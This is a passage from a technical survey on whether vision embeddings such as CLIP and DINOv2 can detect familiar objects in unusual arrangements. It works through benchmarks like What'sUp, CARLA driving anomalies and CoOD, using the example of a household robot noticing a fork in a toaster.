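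Training the probe requires pictures of forks inside toasters, which the builder of a novelty detector does not have. The Mahalanobis distance partly avoids this problem, because it needs no anomalous images and magnifies directions in which normal images vary little. In this model, if the variation were bell-shaped and its covariance were known exactly, the squared distance of a normal frame would average 512, with a standard deviation of 32. The "inside" vector alone would add 228, or about seven standard deviations. The advantage would be smaller, and might disappear, with a covariance estimated from 1,000 kitchen images and real lighting that shifts many entries together. The potential advantage is still a good reason to test this score as well as nearest neighbours.

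### Familiar objects that never appeared together

The same model gives a very different result when two familiar objects appear together for the first time. Suppose the robot has recorded the fork with bread, a plate with the toaster, and bread with a plate, all in the same room, but never the fork with the toaster. A new image of the fork and toaster shares only the room and one object with its nearest neighbour, so its similarity is 2/3.13, or 0.639. An image with an unknown object, such as a waffle iron, has the same similarity, so a nearest-neighbour detector would flag the new pair just as readily.

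A subspace score, which measures only what lies outside the stored embeddings' main directions, can miss the same scene because the stored scenes combine to give the new one:

fork + toaster = (fork + bread) + (plate + toaster) − (bread + plate)

Each bracket also contains the room vector, and the brackets' weights of 1, 1 and −1 add up to 1, so the room vector appears once in the result. For the same reason, the equation still holds if the detector first subtracts the average embedding from everything. Only the new relation and the frame's own variation remain outside the subspace, with a combined length of √(0.04 + 0.09), or 0.36. An ordinary frame has a residual of 0.30 if its relation vector lies inside the subspace, and a frame with an unknown object has a residual of 1.06. A detector with a subspace score could therefore catch every unknown object, such as a waffle iron, but barely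 react to the first frame that shows a fork and a toaster together.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) links this kind of structure to a model's ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. If the link holds, builders face a trade-off. An encoder with additive embeddings will recognize a fork and a toaster whatever objects they appear with, but for the same reason, a subspace score computed from those embeddings will not mark the pair as unusual.

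### Household objects in different positions

Photographs show how far real embeddings resemble this model. *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) introduces What'sUp, a collection of 820 photographs of household objects in 205 sets of four. Within each set, only the position of an object changes. In about half of the pictures, an object is on, under, left of or right of a table or chair. One set, for example, shows a mug in each of those positions. In the rest, an object is in front of, behind, left of or right of another on a black tabletop. The camera was on a tripod, and the lighting hardly changed.

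For each photograph, a model had to choose among four captions that differed only in the preposition. People checked 100 examples and found the right caption obvious in every one. Two versions of CLIP scored 31.0% and 26.1%, where guessing gives 25%. The best of the 18 models, which had been trained further to answer questions about pictures, scored 47.8%. Kamath and colleagues trace part of the problem to training data. Only 0.2% of the captions in LAION-2B, a large collection of captioned web images, contain a common spatial preposition such as "under" or "left of". Someone who posts a picture of a kitchen might write "a cluttered kitchen" without saying where the fork is.

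These scores suggest that adding "a fork in a toaster" to a list of alarm phrases would work poorly. They are weaker evidence about a detector that compares images with images, because the failure may again lie in matching images to text. When Koishigarina and colleagues applied their matrix to What'sUp, training it on colours and objects left the score at 31%, but training it on half of the What'sUp photographs raised the score to 54% on the other half. CLIP's image embeddings therefore contain some information about position, but it was harder to recover than colour, at least from a few hundred photographs.

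Patch embeddings, which describe small squares of the image, retain more information about how objects are arranged than a single embedding of the whole image does. Kang and colleagues compared every patch with every word of a caption and trained a small network to judge the resulting grid of similarities. This raised the score on What'sUp from 30.5% to 63.7% with the same underlying CLIP model, even though the network had been trained on a different collection of photographs. The grid preserves each patch's position, which a single embedding has to compress.

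### Where real embeddings depart from the sum

Kamath and colleagues also tested the image embeddings without any captions. For example, they took the embedding of a picture of a mug on a table, subtracted that of the mug under the table and added that of a bowl under the table. If each position added the same vector for every object, the result should be closer to the picture of the bowl on the table than to pictures of the bowl in the other three positions. They tested 7,200 combinations of objects and positions, and the right picture was closest in only 9% of them, on average over four versions of CLIP.

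The 9% accuracy is below the 25% expected from guessing, so something must pull the result towards a wrong picture. The likely cause is the picture of the bowl under the table, which is both a term in the sum and one of the four candidates. If moving the mug barely changes its embedding, the result stays near this starting picture. In the five-vector model, the result is closest to the right picture only if the relation vector is longer than the frame-to-frame variation, which it isn't at lengths of 0.2 and 0.3. The 9% would therefore fit either a relation vector that is short compared with the differences between two photographs or one that points in different directions for mugs and bowls, and the test can't separate the two.

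The researchers also edited the photographs to colour the objects red, yellow, green or blue, and the same test succeeded in 61% of cases. Colour has a more regular effect than position, but the colour test involved less incidental variation because the coloured versions were edits of the same photographs, while every change of position required a new one. Kamath and colleagues note that even saving a picture in a compressed format changes its CLIP embedding considerably.

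Context can also change what an object contributes to an embedding. Trager and colleagues found that an image generator using CLIP's text embeddings tends to draw "a green house" as a greenhouse. When they built the phrase from separate vectors for "green" and "house", the generator drew a house painted green. The embedding of the whole phrase therefore carries meaning that the separate vectors lack. If an image encoder responded as strongly to a fork in a toaster, the arrangement would stand out far more than in the model. Such a response seems more likely for scenes that people often photograph and name than for kitchen accidents.

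A fork in a toaster slot is also partly hidden, so its vector may shrink, say from 1 to 0.8. The similarity to the stored frame then falls from 0.958 to 0.951, which helps the detector. But an ordinary fork cut off by the edge of the picture also lowers the similarity, so an alarm might have nothing to do with the toaster.

Real CLIP embeddings are not spread evenly in all directions, as Kang and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. Even unrelated images can have embeddings that share a large common part. If every embedding in the model contained an extra vector of length 2, the three similarities in the table would be 0.987, 0.982 and 0.842, and the moved fork would lower the similarity by less than 0.006. A detector can remove this common part by first subtracting the average embedding of the nominal set, which is easy to try.

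### Pictures that CLIP barely tells apart

Visibly different pictures can have very similar CLIP embeddings. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched two large image collections for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, which was trained only on images. They call these CLIP-blind pairs. One pair shows a dog facing left in the first picture and right in the second. If a robot's nominal set contained one picture from such a pair, the other would have a nearest-neighbour score below −0.95, which many thresholds would treat as normal.

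Tong and colleagues wrote questions about the differences in 150 pairs of pictures, and people answered 95.7% of them correctly. They then used a language model to sort the differences into nine types, including position and state, and assembled 15 pairs for each type. A CLIP-like model passed a pair only if it matched both pictures to the right descriptions. The standard CLIP model passed two of the 15 pairs about position and three of those about state. Among ten models of different sizes and training data, the best passed five pairs about position and 11 about state. Tong and colleagues conclude that larger models and more data helped with state and colour but did not solve the other types. With 15 pairs per type, one pair changes a model's score by almost seven percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

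The search kept only pairs that DINOv2 separated, so these pairs cannot show whether DINOv2 should replace CLIP. A search in the opposite direction might well find pairs that CLIP separates and DINOv2 does not. The pairs are also extreme cases from very large collections, so they prove that blind spots exist but do not show how often a kitchen camera would encounter one.

### Object states

*Do Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Encode Object States?* (Newman, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether CLIP could match images to captions that gave an object's state. The 25,735 images were frames from instructional videos in which people cut, peel, melt or fry things, and they showed 96 states of 44 kinds of object. For each frame, CLIP had to choose among ten captions, some of which named the same object in another state. It chose a caption with the right object in 92% of the frames but the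 right state in only 61%. Adding captions that described the wrong state in similar words, such as "an apple that is cut" for a whole apple, lowered the score for states to 41%.

Newman and colleagues suspected that the rest of the scene was interfering with the model's results, so they cropped the pictures to the object. On one set of test pictures, cropping raised accuracy at linking colours to shapes from 7% to 94%. It made almost no difference to recognising states. In a subset with hand-drawn boxes, CLIP scored 65.5% on whole pictures and 64.2% on cropped ones. A builder who computes one embedding per object can therefore expect less confusion between objects, but the detector won't automatically become more sensitive to a cut cable or a broken plate.

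When the image embeddings were flattened onto a plane, pictures of the same object in opposite states, with bacon as the example, did not form clearly separate groups. Cropping a picture moved its embedding more than changing the object's state did. Flattening distorts distances, so this is weaker evidence than measured similarities would be. The practical risk is that the score may change more when the robot moves closer to the pan than when the bacon burns.

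If a model is good at recognizing objects, a change in an object's state should change its embedding only slightly. Kang and colleagues require the embeddings of two pictures of one object with different attributes to be more similar than those of two different objects, and conclude that an attribute can change the object's embedding only slightly. The same reasoning applies to state. A whole plate and a broken one should both be close to "a photo of a plate", so the encoder has to put them close to each other.

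Training a better encoder has helped more with state than with position. SigLIP is a model similar to CLIP with a different training objective, and several of these studies tested its first version:

| Test | Guessing | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of household objects in What'sUp (Kang and colleagues) | 25% | 31.9% | 26.0% |
| Pairs that differ in position (Tong and colleagues) | 25% | 13.3% | 20.0% |
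| Pairs that differ in state (Tong and colleagues) | 25% | 20.0% | 53.3% |
| State of an object, ten captions (Newman and colleagues) | 10% | 65.5% | 79.1% |
| The same, with similarly worded wrong captions (Newman and colleagues) | 10% | 46.3% | 57.2% |

The rows use different versions of CLIP, so results can be compared only within a row. None of these studies tested SigLIP 2 or DINOv3, the successors of SigLIP and DINOv2. According to its developers, SigLIP 2 improves localization and the embeddings of individual patches, which could help a detector notice a moved fork. Whether it does is an open question, so a builder with a newer encoder can't assume that the old failures remain or that they are fixed.

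The videos in Newman and colleagues' collection show irreversible changes, such as cutting or frying, but many household hazards are reversible, such as an open oven door or a burner left on. For *STATUS Bench*, Ukai, Kurita and Inoue (2025) collected 404 pairs of frames from first-person videos that look much alike but show an object in different states. They tested models that answer questions about pictures in words. These models do far more processing than a novelty detector. A model had to match each picture to its description, each description to its picture, and the pair to a description of the change. The probability of guessing all of these correctly is 0.5⁴ × 0.25, or 1.6%. Without further training, most of the openly available models did no better than that, even when they scored well on one of the tasks alone.

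This result is about naming a state consistently. A detector has an easier task because it can react to a change without naming it. Ukai and colleagues did not measure the distance between the embeddings of their paired frames, but the frames would suit that measurement well because the only large difference within a pair is the state.

### States that a camera does not show

Newman and colleagues define an object's state as something a viewer can recognize from visual data. This definition excludes some states of household objects. A pan that came off the burner a minute ago can look exactly like a cold one. A closed carton may be full or empty, and a kettle may have boiled just before the robot entered the kitchen.

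If a robot has only single images from an ordinary camera, no choice of encoder, score or threshold can distinguish a hot pan from a cold one that looks identical. The same pixels produce the same embedding, so both pans get the same score. Sometimes steam, a glowing burner or an indicator light indirectly shows that the pan is hot, but the detector then depends on a small patch of the image. Otherwise the robot needs another source of information, such as a thermal sensor to measure the pan's temperature or a log of when the burner was on, which can show that the pan may still be hot.

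## Tests on driving scenes with familiar objects in the wrong place

Moving a fork changes CLIP's embedding only slightly, and whether that change triggers an alarm depends on the rest of the detector. Some of the most direct tests of complete detectors, with a nominal set and a threshold, come from research on self-driving cars. In a simulator, a researcher can take an object that is common on roads, such as a stop sign, billboard, truck or traffic light, and put it in the wrong place along a route the car has already driven. A household robot's detector needs a similar test.

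### The CARLA dataset

Elhafsi and colleagues built their dataset in CARLA to recreate the Tesla incidents with the truck and the billboards. A simulated car with one forward-facing camera drove through five types of scenario, spread over suburban, urban, rural and highway settings:

| Scenario | Cases | What the car meets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop signs | 10 | Stop signs at intersections |
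| Ordinary traffic lights | 10 | Working traffic lights |
| Stop sign on a billboard | 16 | A billboard or poster that shows a stop sign |
| Traffic light on a truck | 18 | A truck carrying a traffic light |
| Strange objects | 15 | An airplane, boat, elephant, robot or train in the next lane |

The strange objects are new, so they provide a useful contrast with familiar objects in the wrong place. A detector that reacts only to unseen objects should catch the elephant and miss the billboard. Every anomaly was also dangerous because it made the simulated car stop somewhere unsafe, such as in the middle of an intersection or on a freeway.

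The billboard is a cleaner test of placement than the truck scenes because stop signs and billboards both appear in the ordinary scenes. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether they ever appeared in the same frame, so the anomaly could be a new co-occurrence rather than a new arrangement. The truck scenes include a Tesla Cybertruck, and Ronecker and colleagues note that no Cybertruck appears in the nominal set. A detector could therefore flag the unfamiliar truck without responding to the traffic light on it.

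Elhafsi and colleagues counted an anomaly as caught if the detector raised an alarm in at least one frame while the anomaly was in view, but they counted false alarms frame by frame. A detector that raised alarms at random on 5% of frames would therefore catch about 40% of the anomalies that stay in view for ten frames, which is five seconds at their sampling rate.

Elhafsi and colleagues tested two older detectors alongside their own monitor, which had a language model reason about a written description of the scene. One, a Mahalanobis distance computed on image features from the car's object detector, caught 67% of the strange objects, 47% of the trucks and 31% of the billboards. The other, SCOD, estimates how uncertain the object detector is about its output. It caught 63% of the trucks but only 13% of the billboards and 7% of the strange objects. They link SCOD's success with the trucks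 to the Cybertruck, which the car's vision system often failed to detect.

The Mahalanobis detector's result on billboards is worse than it looks, because in the billboard episodes it also flagged 30% of the frames in which no anomaly was visible. Random alarms at that rate would have caught about half of the billboards that stayed in view for just two frames. The detector flagged only 5% of frames in the ordinary episodes, which supplied both its nominal set and its threshold. The rate probably rose because the billboard episodes took place on stretches of road missing from the nominal set.

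### CLIP on known and unknown roads

Sinha and colleagues tested the effect of missing roads directly. They used the billboards and trucks but not the strange objects, and built two kinds of memory-based detector. One computes a single CLIP embedding for each camera frame. The other turns the frame into a written list of objects and embeds the list with Mistral, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. Both average the similarities to the five nearest stored embeddings and set the threshold at the 95% quantile of the nominal scores.

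| What the detector embeds | Are the anomalies' routes in the nominal set? | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image (CLIP) | Yes | 86% | 5% |
| Image (CLIP) | No | 99% | 57% |
| Corrected object list (Mistral) | Yes | 95% | 5% |
| Corrected object list (Mistral) | No | 96% | 19% |

In the first row, the nominal set contained frames from the same routes without the billboard or truck. This is like testing a robot in a kitchen where it has worked for months. In the second row, the researchers withheld every normal frame from those routes, as if the robot had just moved to another house. The detector then caught nearly every anomaly but also flagged more than half of the normal frames.

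Sinha and colleagues explain that CLIP embeddings mix visual features with the meaning of a scene, so the slight visual novelty of an unseen route is enough to cause an alarm. The threshold probably contributed too, although they do not discuss this. They set it by leaving out only the frame being scored, whereas Ronecker and colleagues left out the whole drive that the frame came from. Suppose frames from the same drive have similarities of 0.98 and frames from different roads never exceed 0.93. A threshold of −0.97 would then accept ordinary frames from known drives and flag every frame from a new road.

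The 86% is encouraging for a robot that stays in one home, but it may show only that CLIP reacts when something appears in a known view. The nominal set held the same stretch of road without the truck, so the truck's presence would probably lower the similarity, whatever it was carrying. Driving the same routes past an ordinary truck and past a billboard showing something harmless would test this. If the detector flagged those scenes just as often, its alarms would not depend on the traffic light or the stop sign. Sinha and colleagues report no such control for the CARLA images.

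The difference matters because moving a fork from the counter into the toaster adds nothing new to the picture. In the five-vector model of a kitchen image, adding one harmless object with a vector of length 1 lowers the similarity to the stored frame from 0.971 to 0.846. Moving the fork lowers it only to 0.958, about a tenth as much. A detector could therefore match CLIP's performance on the known roads and still fail to notice that the fork is in the toaster.

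The CLIP results are also hard to compare with those of the older detectors. For billboards and trucks together, the Mahalanobis detector caught 40% of the anomalies and flagged 13% of the normal frames, but its nominal set contained only the ordinary episodes, while CLIP's included the anomalies' routes. The two sets of results may also be counted differently. The dataset has 35 billboard and truck anomalies, so a detector that missed one would catch 97%, and none could catch exactly 99%. The CLIP results are therefore probably based on single frames or averaged over several runs.

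### Turning the scene into words first

The Mistral detector depends on OWL-ViT, an object detector that searches an image for objects matching phrases the user supplies. Elhafsi and colleagues had paired object names with phrases such as "near the road", so the list of detected objects could record where an object was as well as what it was. Sinha and colleagues inserted the list into a text describing the robot, its task and the purpose of the monitoring. They found that embedding only an object's name did not capture how the object related to the robot and its surroundings.

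The 95% true positive rate comes from object lists that the researchers had corrected by removing false detections and adding anomalies that OWL-ViT had missed. With OWL-ViT's uncorrected output, accuracy was about 70% at best, versus 94% with the corrected lists. OWL-ViT often described a real stop sign as "an image of a stop sign", so normal and anomalous scenes produced nearly the same text. Sinha and colleagues attribute these errors to the simulator's artificial look and expect better results on real images.

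The higher accuracy shows that a text embedding can reveal an unusual relation if the description states that relation correctly. A household robot with this design would need an object detector that reliably distinguishes "a fork in the toaster" from "a fork beside the toaster". If the detector gets the preposition wrong, the language model cannot correct the error from the text.

Text did help on unknown roads: withholding the routes raised the false positive rate from 5% to 19%, a much smaller increase than CLIP's. A new road can look different and still produce a familiar list of objects. The remaining increase may come from unfamiliar combinations of objects in the lists, but the paper doesn't break down these false alarms.

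The size of the language model also mattered. MPNet, with 110 million parameters, caught only 69% of the anomalies at the same 5% false positive rate, even with corrected lists. Its accuracy generally fell as the lists grew longer, while Mistral's stayed steady. On shorter descriptions, with at most three objects, the two models did about equally well. In one of these text-only tests, with 18,400 scenarios for an air taxi, MPNet reached 93% accuracy and Mistral 94%, even though some anomalies differed subtly from normal scenes, such as "a swarming flock of birds" instead of "a flying bird". Testing a text detector on simple scenes could therefore lead a builder to overestimate how well it will do in a cluttered kitchen.

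In the text-only tests, Sinha and colleagues separately varied the number of stored descriptions and the share of normal concepts that those descriptions covered. Accuracy rose steadily with coverage, while extra descriptions brought diminishing gains. This suggests that when collecting a nominal set for a home, recording an hour of an unusual but harmless activity, such as baking, is more useful than recording another hour of an empty kitchen.

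### A drone that reacted to an object's position

In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues had a real drone land on a red box in a room with a bicycle tyre, a football and a drill on the floor. OWL-ViT listed objects and their positions, such as "on the ground" or "on the red box", and MPNet turned these descriptions into embeddings. The nominal recordings included other drones on the ground, and the detector raised an alarm when another drone was on the red box instead. A slower language model then sent the landing drone to a blue box, or to a holding area if the blue box was also occupied.

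This resembles the case of the fork and the toaster, because a familiar object caused an alarm by being in a new position. But the researchers had supplied the distinction between the ground and the box in advance, so the detector did not have to infer from the pixels that the box was important. Someone building a detector for the home could likewise specify a few dangerous places in advance, such as the toaster's slot or the top of the stove.

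How the researchers filled the nominal set also affected what the detector could notice. They listed every object description that appeared in the recordings and stored every combination of up to four. If the drill and the football had each been recorded on the ground, the set contained them as a pair, even if the camera had never captured them together. New combinations of familiar descriptions therefore counted as normal, while a familiar object in a new position could still raise the score. This would suit a household where objects often appear together in new but harmless ways.

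The researchers chose the threshold using a second set of recordings, which included unfamiliar objects and objects placed on the box, and required the detector to catch at least 90% of those anomalies. The experiment therefore does not show how well such a detector works with a threshold set from normal images alone. Someone building a detector for a home would usually have no comparable examples of anomalies.

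The detector also raised an alarm for a keyboard on the ground, an object that did not appear in the nominal recordings. The drone slowed down to wait for the language model, which correctly classified the keyboard as harmless, and then landed. The model took about three seconds on average to respond. Occasional delays like this may be acceptable, but a detector that flagged 57% of normal frames, as CLIP did on unknown roads, would keep a robot waiting most of the time.

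### Embeddings of patches and objects

A single embedding of a whole image may not capture a small change in one corner, so Ronecker and colleagues used the CARLA scenes to test DINOv2 embeddings of smaller regions. Their patch detector divides an image into 256 square patches and compares each patch's embedding with stored patch embeddings. Their object detector uses two other models, OWLv2 and SAM2, to find objects and trace their outlines, then averages the patch embeddings within each outline to produce one embedding per object. Both detectors ignore very small flagged regions, which are often noise.

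The researchers compared these detectors with GPT-4o, a model that can answer questions about images. Each cell gives the true positive rate, followed by the false positive rate:

| Detector | Unseen objects | Traffic light on a truck | Stop sign on a billboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch embeddings | 57% / 33% | 37% / 38% | 4% / 33% |
| Object embeddings | 37% / 18% | 54% / 17% | 17% / 11% |
| GPT-4o | 62% / 8% | 30% / 6% | 12% / 3% |

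The patch detector did best on unseen objects and failed almost completely on the billboard, the scenario with the most familiar parts. Ronecker and colleagues conclude that it responds mainly to visual novelty. One of their images supports this, since the detector marked the unfamiliar Cybertruck but not the traffic light the truck was carrying. Many of the detector's false alarms came from patches of vegetation and unusual buildings, which were probably rare in the nominal set.

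The way a patch detector computes its score helps explain the result. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* describes the standard method, which scores each patch as 1 minus its cosine similarity to the most similar stored patch.

That 2025 paper then scores the whole image by averaging the highest 1% of its patch scores. Because the nearest stored patch can come from any frame and any position, part of a stop sign on a billboard can match part of a real stop sign at an intersection. DINOv2 combines information across patches before producing their embeddings, so a patch's embedding can reflect its surroundings, but this evidently did little to help detect the billboard.

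Ronecker and colleagues publish a different formula, which uses the highest similarity between any new patch and any stored patch. Suppose an image has three patches whose best matches have similarities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.60. The published formula gives the image a score of −0.99, so one patch of familiar asphalt makes the entire scene look normal. The standard method gives the patches scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.40, so the third patch stands out. The paper's heatmaps show a separate value for each patch, so the program probably used something like the standard method. Using the standard method would also avoid this problem in a copy of the detector.

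It is also unclear what counted as a true positive. The caption of the results table refers to classifying whole frames, but the methods section adds a stricter rule for locating anomalies. Under that rule, the overlap between the flagged area and the real anomaly must be at least 30% of the area they cover together.

Two results suggest that the table uses the overlap rule. In the billboard scenario, the patch detector raised alarms in 33% of normal frames but had a true positive rate of 4%. If any alarm in the frame had counted as a detection, the billboard would have had to make alarms much less frequent. Ignoring small flagged regions also raised the object detector's true positive rate on billboards from 6% to 17%. At a fixed threshold, removing flagged regions cannot turn a missed frame into a detected one, but it can improve the overlap. The researchers may also have changed the threshold,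 so this second result is weaker evidence.

If the overlap rule applies, the patch detector may have raised alarms in many billboard frames, but for a bush or a building instead of the billboard. The two rates also would not be comparable in the usual way. Nearly equal rates, such as 37% and 38%, would normally indicate guessing, but an alarm in the right place is less likely to occur by chance than an alarm somewhere in the frame. GPT-4o answered only in words and marked no area, so its results must have been scored by a more lenient rule.

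Object embeddings did better on both unusual placements. On the truck scenes, they caught 54% of the anomalies and often marked the truck and traffic light together. An embedding averaged over both may capture the unusual combination, but the unfamiliar Cybertruck could also explain the result. A run with an empty Cybertruck would help separate the two explanations, but the paper reports none. The billboard scenes avoid this problem, and there object embeddings caught only 17%.

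The object detector caught fewer unseen objects than trucks with traffic lights, so simple novelty cannot fully explain its results. Its object outlines may also have affected them. The simulator's images sometimes led OWLv2 to detect one streetlight several times, and SAM2 then split it into fragments that looked anomalous. Ronecker and colleagues also warn that analysing embeddings in isolation may lose the wider context needed to recognise an unusual combination.

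GPT-4o's errors had a different cause. In one frame, it recognised the stop sign on the billboard but classified it as a normal safety reminder. In another, it correctly called the scene anomalous, but its reason was that the truck seemed badly aligned, not the traffic light. The researchers used a version from November 2024 and gave it only a few examples in the prompt, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

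### Why the two studies give such different results

CLIP caught 86% of the anomalies with few false alarms in one study, while DINOv2 patches did poorly in the other. It would be wrong to conclude that CLIP is the better encoder for this task, because several other things differed:

| | Sinha and colleagues | Ronecker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | One CLIP embedding per image | DINOv2 embeddings of patches or objects |
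| Nominal set | With or without the anomalies' routes | Ordinary scenes on several maps |
| Data left out when setting the threshold | One frame | The whole recording |
| What counts as a detection | Probably an alarm anywhere in the frame | Probably an alarm that overlaps the anomaly |

The choice of nominal set may matter most. If it includes the test routes, a whole-image detector can compare a road with the truck on it to the same road without it. When those routes were left out, CLIP's false positive rate was even higher than that of the DINOv2 patches. Ronecker and colleagues do not report whether their nominal set included the exact routes where the anomalies appeared, so their results may be comparable to either CLIP condition.

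The choice of embedding also affects what can count as new. A billboard that appears beside a known road changes the embedding of the whole image, even if every part of the billboard is familiar. A patch detector compares the parts separately and can match each one to a familiar patch. In a known kitchen, whole-image CLIP embeddings would therefore have an advantage over patch embeddings, but only when something enters the scene. If a familiar object moves within the kitchen, the whole-image embedding may change very little, and each patch may still match a familiar one.

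The thresholds also differed. Sinha and colleagues set theirs to flag 5% of normal frames. Ronecker and colleagues describe a quantile too, but they write that they determined their thresholds empirically, and their patch detector flagged about a third of normal frames. They found that the best threshold varied between scenarios, because the billboards scored much closer to normal scenes than the trucks or unseen objects did. A threshold that detects an unfamiliar object, such as a waffle iron, may therefore be too high to detect familiar objects in a new combination, such as a fork in a toaster.

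The way detections are counted can greatly affect the language-model results. Sinha and colleagues report that GPT-4V caught 89% of the billboards and trucks when it reasoned step by step. In the later study, the newer GPT-4o caught 30% of the trucks and 12% of the billboards. The studies used different prompts and may also have used different units of counting. If a model detects a billboard in 12% of frames and its errors are independent, it has a 72% chance of detecting the billboard at least once in ten frames. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real gain would be smaller.

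A fair comparison of the encoders would use the same nominal set, threshold rule and definition of a detection for both. Until someone runs this comparison, the two studies support only the conclusion that image embeddings can reveal something added to a familiar view. Neither study shows that embeddings reliably reveal an unusual relation between things that were already there.

### Later driving studies

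Several newer studies report good results with embeddings, but for other kinds of anomaly. In *Real-World On-Vehicle Evaluation of Embedding-Based Anomaly Detection*, Schotschneider, Bogdoll and colleagues (2026) used a detector that compares image patches with those of a single reference image, and ran it on a real vehicle. It highlighted unusual objects in various scenes. On public benchmarks, its average precision (the share of flagged pixels that are truly anomalous, summarised across thresholds) ranged from 26.4% on Fishyscapes Lost & Found to 70.8% on Road Anomaly. These results are for unusual objects on the road, so they do not establish how the detector would treat a familiar object in the wrong place.

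*AD4AD* (2026) tested eight anomaly detectors designed for inspecting industrial products on the simulated driving dataset AnoVox. Most were nearly perfect at deciding whether an image contained an anomaly, but they were less accurate at locating it. Small or distant objects and curved roads caused particular difficulty. A fork in a toaster is also small in a camera image, so a detector with high accuracy on whole images might still miss it.

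*SENSE-VAD* (2026) is better suited to testing relations. Its 65 anomaly clips include a dog leaving its owner, a bag abandoned at the roadside and a child running away from a guardian. The people, animals and objects are ordinary, but the relation between them makes the scene anomalous. The researchers varied the town, time of day and weather within each type of anomaly so a model could not rely on the background. However, many of these relations develop over time, so a detector that compares single frames could miss them even with an excellent encoder.

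Other researchers use models that reason about images in words instead of embedding distances. The system in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* first describes the street, infrastructure, movable objects and environment separately, then judges the scene from the image and these descriptions. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes running a compressed model of this kind alongside the car's main controls, allowing half a second for each decision. That would be fast enough for many household tasks, but a robot would have to wait for the answer before pressing a toaster's lever.

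Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, tested a system that judges the car's behaviour rather than the scene. It predicts what the car should do in an unusual scene and compares this with what the car actually does. On 235 generated clips, it detected 77.3% of the inappropriate actions, compared with 53.6% for a model that judged the video in one step. It also wrongly flagged 12.0% of the appropriate actions, compared with 7.2% for the one-step model. A similar system for the kitchen robot would let it wipe the counter beside a toaster that has a fork in it, but not press the toaster's lever.

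## Tests on objects and products assembled from familiar parts

In the driving tests, the misplaced traffic light was always on a truck, so the truck itself could have triggered the alarm. Tests on single objects can avoid this problem. For example, a cup with its handle on the inside has the same parts as an ordinary cup and differs only in how they are assembled. Factory inspection provides a second kind of test, with photographs of products packed or labelled incorrectly.

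### Cups with the handle inside

Liu and colleagues built two test sets of wrongly assembled objects. For the first, an image generator drew a "surreal industrial design prototype" of an object with one part mounted in an impossible position. It then drew a normal version from the same prompt and random seed, with the part where it belongs. The researchers inspected the pictures and removed those in which the parts themselves looked substantially different. Most of the error rates they report for this set are multiples of 1/112, so it probably contains about 112 wrongly assembled objects.

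The second set uses real photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted by class. The researchers put 25 classes into ten groups with similar parts. One group, for example, contains rocking chairs, folding chairs and barber chairs. Each class in a group takes a turn as the normal class, and the others count as anomalies. The classes differ in more than how their parts are assembled. For example, a unicycle also has fewer wheels than a tricycle. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and generated the first set because of it.

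Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the FPR95, for detectors that use the same CLIP model:

| Detector | Usual ImageNet benchmark | Regrouped classes | Generated objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum concept matching | 90.2% / 37.6% | 68.8% / 78.0% | 54.5% / 95.5% |
| NegLabel | 94.2% / 25.4% | 68.4% / 75.5% | 55.6% / 92.9% |
| EOE | 93.3% / 26.2% | 68.6% / 74.9% | 51.3% / 99.1% |
| ViM | 61.9% / 69.4% | 55.6% / 89.3% | 76.3% / 55.4% |
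| CoOD, fast version | 95.4% / 17.9% | 64.6% / 83.4% | 81.1% / 58.0% |
| CoOD, full version | 96.2% / 18.6% | 75.4% / 66.7% | 94.2% / 46.4% |

CoOD is the researchers' own method. On the regrouped classes, maximum concept matching caught 22.0% of the anomalies at a threshold that flags 5% of normal images, a far smaller share than on the usual benchmark but larger than on the generated objects. NegLabel and EOE, which add names of things that should be flagged, did better on the usual benchmark but performed close to chance on the generated objects, as expected from their design.

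### Why ViM did better on the generated objects

ViM, which combines a classifier's output with the part of an embedding outside the familiar subspace, detected 44.6% of the generated anomalies. But it had the lowest AUROC of the detectors on the usual benchmark and the second lowest on the regrouped classes. Either impossible assemblies push embeddings out of the subspace, or ViM responded to flaws from the image generator.

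A generally artificial look can't explain the result, because the normal pictures came from the same generator and their prompts also included the word "surreal". But a part in an impossible position is harder to draw. The generator might blend a handle into the wall of the cup or leave it half finished, and a human inspector might miss a slight distortion. Any such flaw would raise ViM's residual if it moved the embedding in an unfamiliar direction.

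Two other results make this explanation plausible. ViM did poorly on the regrouped classes, which consist of real photographs. The fast version of CoOD detected 42.0% of the generated anomalies, although it doesn't locate parts and only compares one embedding of the whole picture with the names of objects and their parts. It may have responded to handles that looked less like handles, either because the generator drew them badly or because the cup hid them.

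Nobody has yet separated these causes. Researchers could do so by photographing real cups with handles glued inside, or by having the generator draw unusual but possible positions, which should be easier to draw cleanly. Until then, ViM's 76.3% is weak evidence that a residual score detects arrangement.

### Scoring the parts and their positions

The full version of CoOD adds two scores, both of which are higher for normal objects. The first, the component shift score, checks whether each part looks as it should. A language model lists the visible parts of every class. For a toaster, the list is slots, lever, body, tray, grille and knobs. The prompt tells the model to leave out words such as "left" and "top", because CLIP responds poorly to them.

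CoOD then locates each part in the picture using a heat map of the regions that match the part's name. It zooms in on the object, blurs everything except the part and computes an embedding of the result. To get the score, CoOD multiplies the picture's match to the class name by the average match of the parts to their names. For example, if a picture matches "cup" at 0.8 and the four parts match at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, the score is 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. A damaged handle should lower this score, but an intact handle in the wrong place may not.

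The compositional consistency score is meant to catch the misplaced handle:

1. CoOD selects four patches in each part, choosing those whose embeddings are closest to the part's own embedding.
2. It takes a stored normal picture of the same class and pairs the patches of the two pictures one to one, so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. It finds the shift, rotation, stretch and skew that best bring the new patches onto the positions of their partners, and measures the average distance that remains.
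4. It repeats this for the other stored pictures and keeps the one with the smallest misfit.
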